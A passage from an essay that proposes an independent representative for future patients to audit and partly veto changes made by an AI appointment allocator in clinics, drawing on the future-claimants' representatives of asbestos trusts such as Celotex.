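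An AI allocator could have a similar representative, with access to its logs, the right to object and the power to stop a change in the reserve. Few clinics could afford their own representative, so one person, perhaps paid by the health authority, could serve dozens of them. A representative could also speak for teams that have not yet submitted jobs to a computing cluster, or for next year's applicants to a grant fund.

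The representative's access should include past versions of the allocator, so that she can run the replay and shuffling tests without relying on the operator's results. She also needs a budget for surveys of people who never asked. She can usually work with records that contain no names, to protect patients' privacy.

Standing lets her object without first finding an injured patient, as ordinary complaints procedures may require. A patient who will fall ill next month can't come forward today. In a dispute over funding another asbestos trust, a court allowed both the future claimants' representative and the present claimants' committee to take part, according to FindLaw.

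The Celotex arrangement would be too weak for the last power, because consultation alone would not let the representative stop a cut in the reserve. But requiring her consent every morning would be impractical, so the clinic could let the software move the protection level between five and eight as the forecast changes. The clinic would need her consent to go below five, change the value of an urgent visit, bring forward the noon release or stop recording abandoned calls. If she objected, the old rule would stay in force for up to ten working days while the health authority decided.

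A veto over reductions could also make the reserve too large. Clinic managers might hesitate to raise it during an outbreak if they feared they couldn't lower it afterwards, and routine patients would lose slots that nobody used. Temporary increases should therefore expire automatically. The representative should have to support an objection with evidence, such as a replay in which the proposed rule misses the agreed minimum fill rate for urgent patients. Routine patients also need a representative, as present claimants have at the Celotex trust.

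The health authority should choose the representative without a nomination from the clinic or the allocator's supplier, to avoid the doubts raised about asbestos representatives. A single fixed term would remove the incentive to seek reappointment, though each new representative would have to learn the system. Appointing two representatives with staggered terms would preserve some experience but add a second salary.
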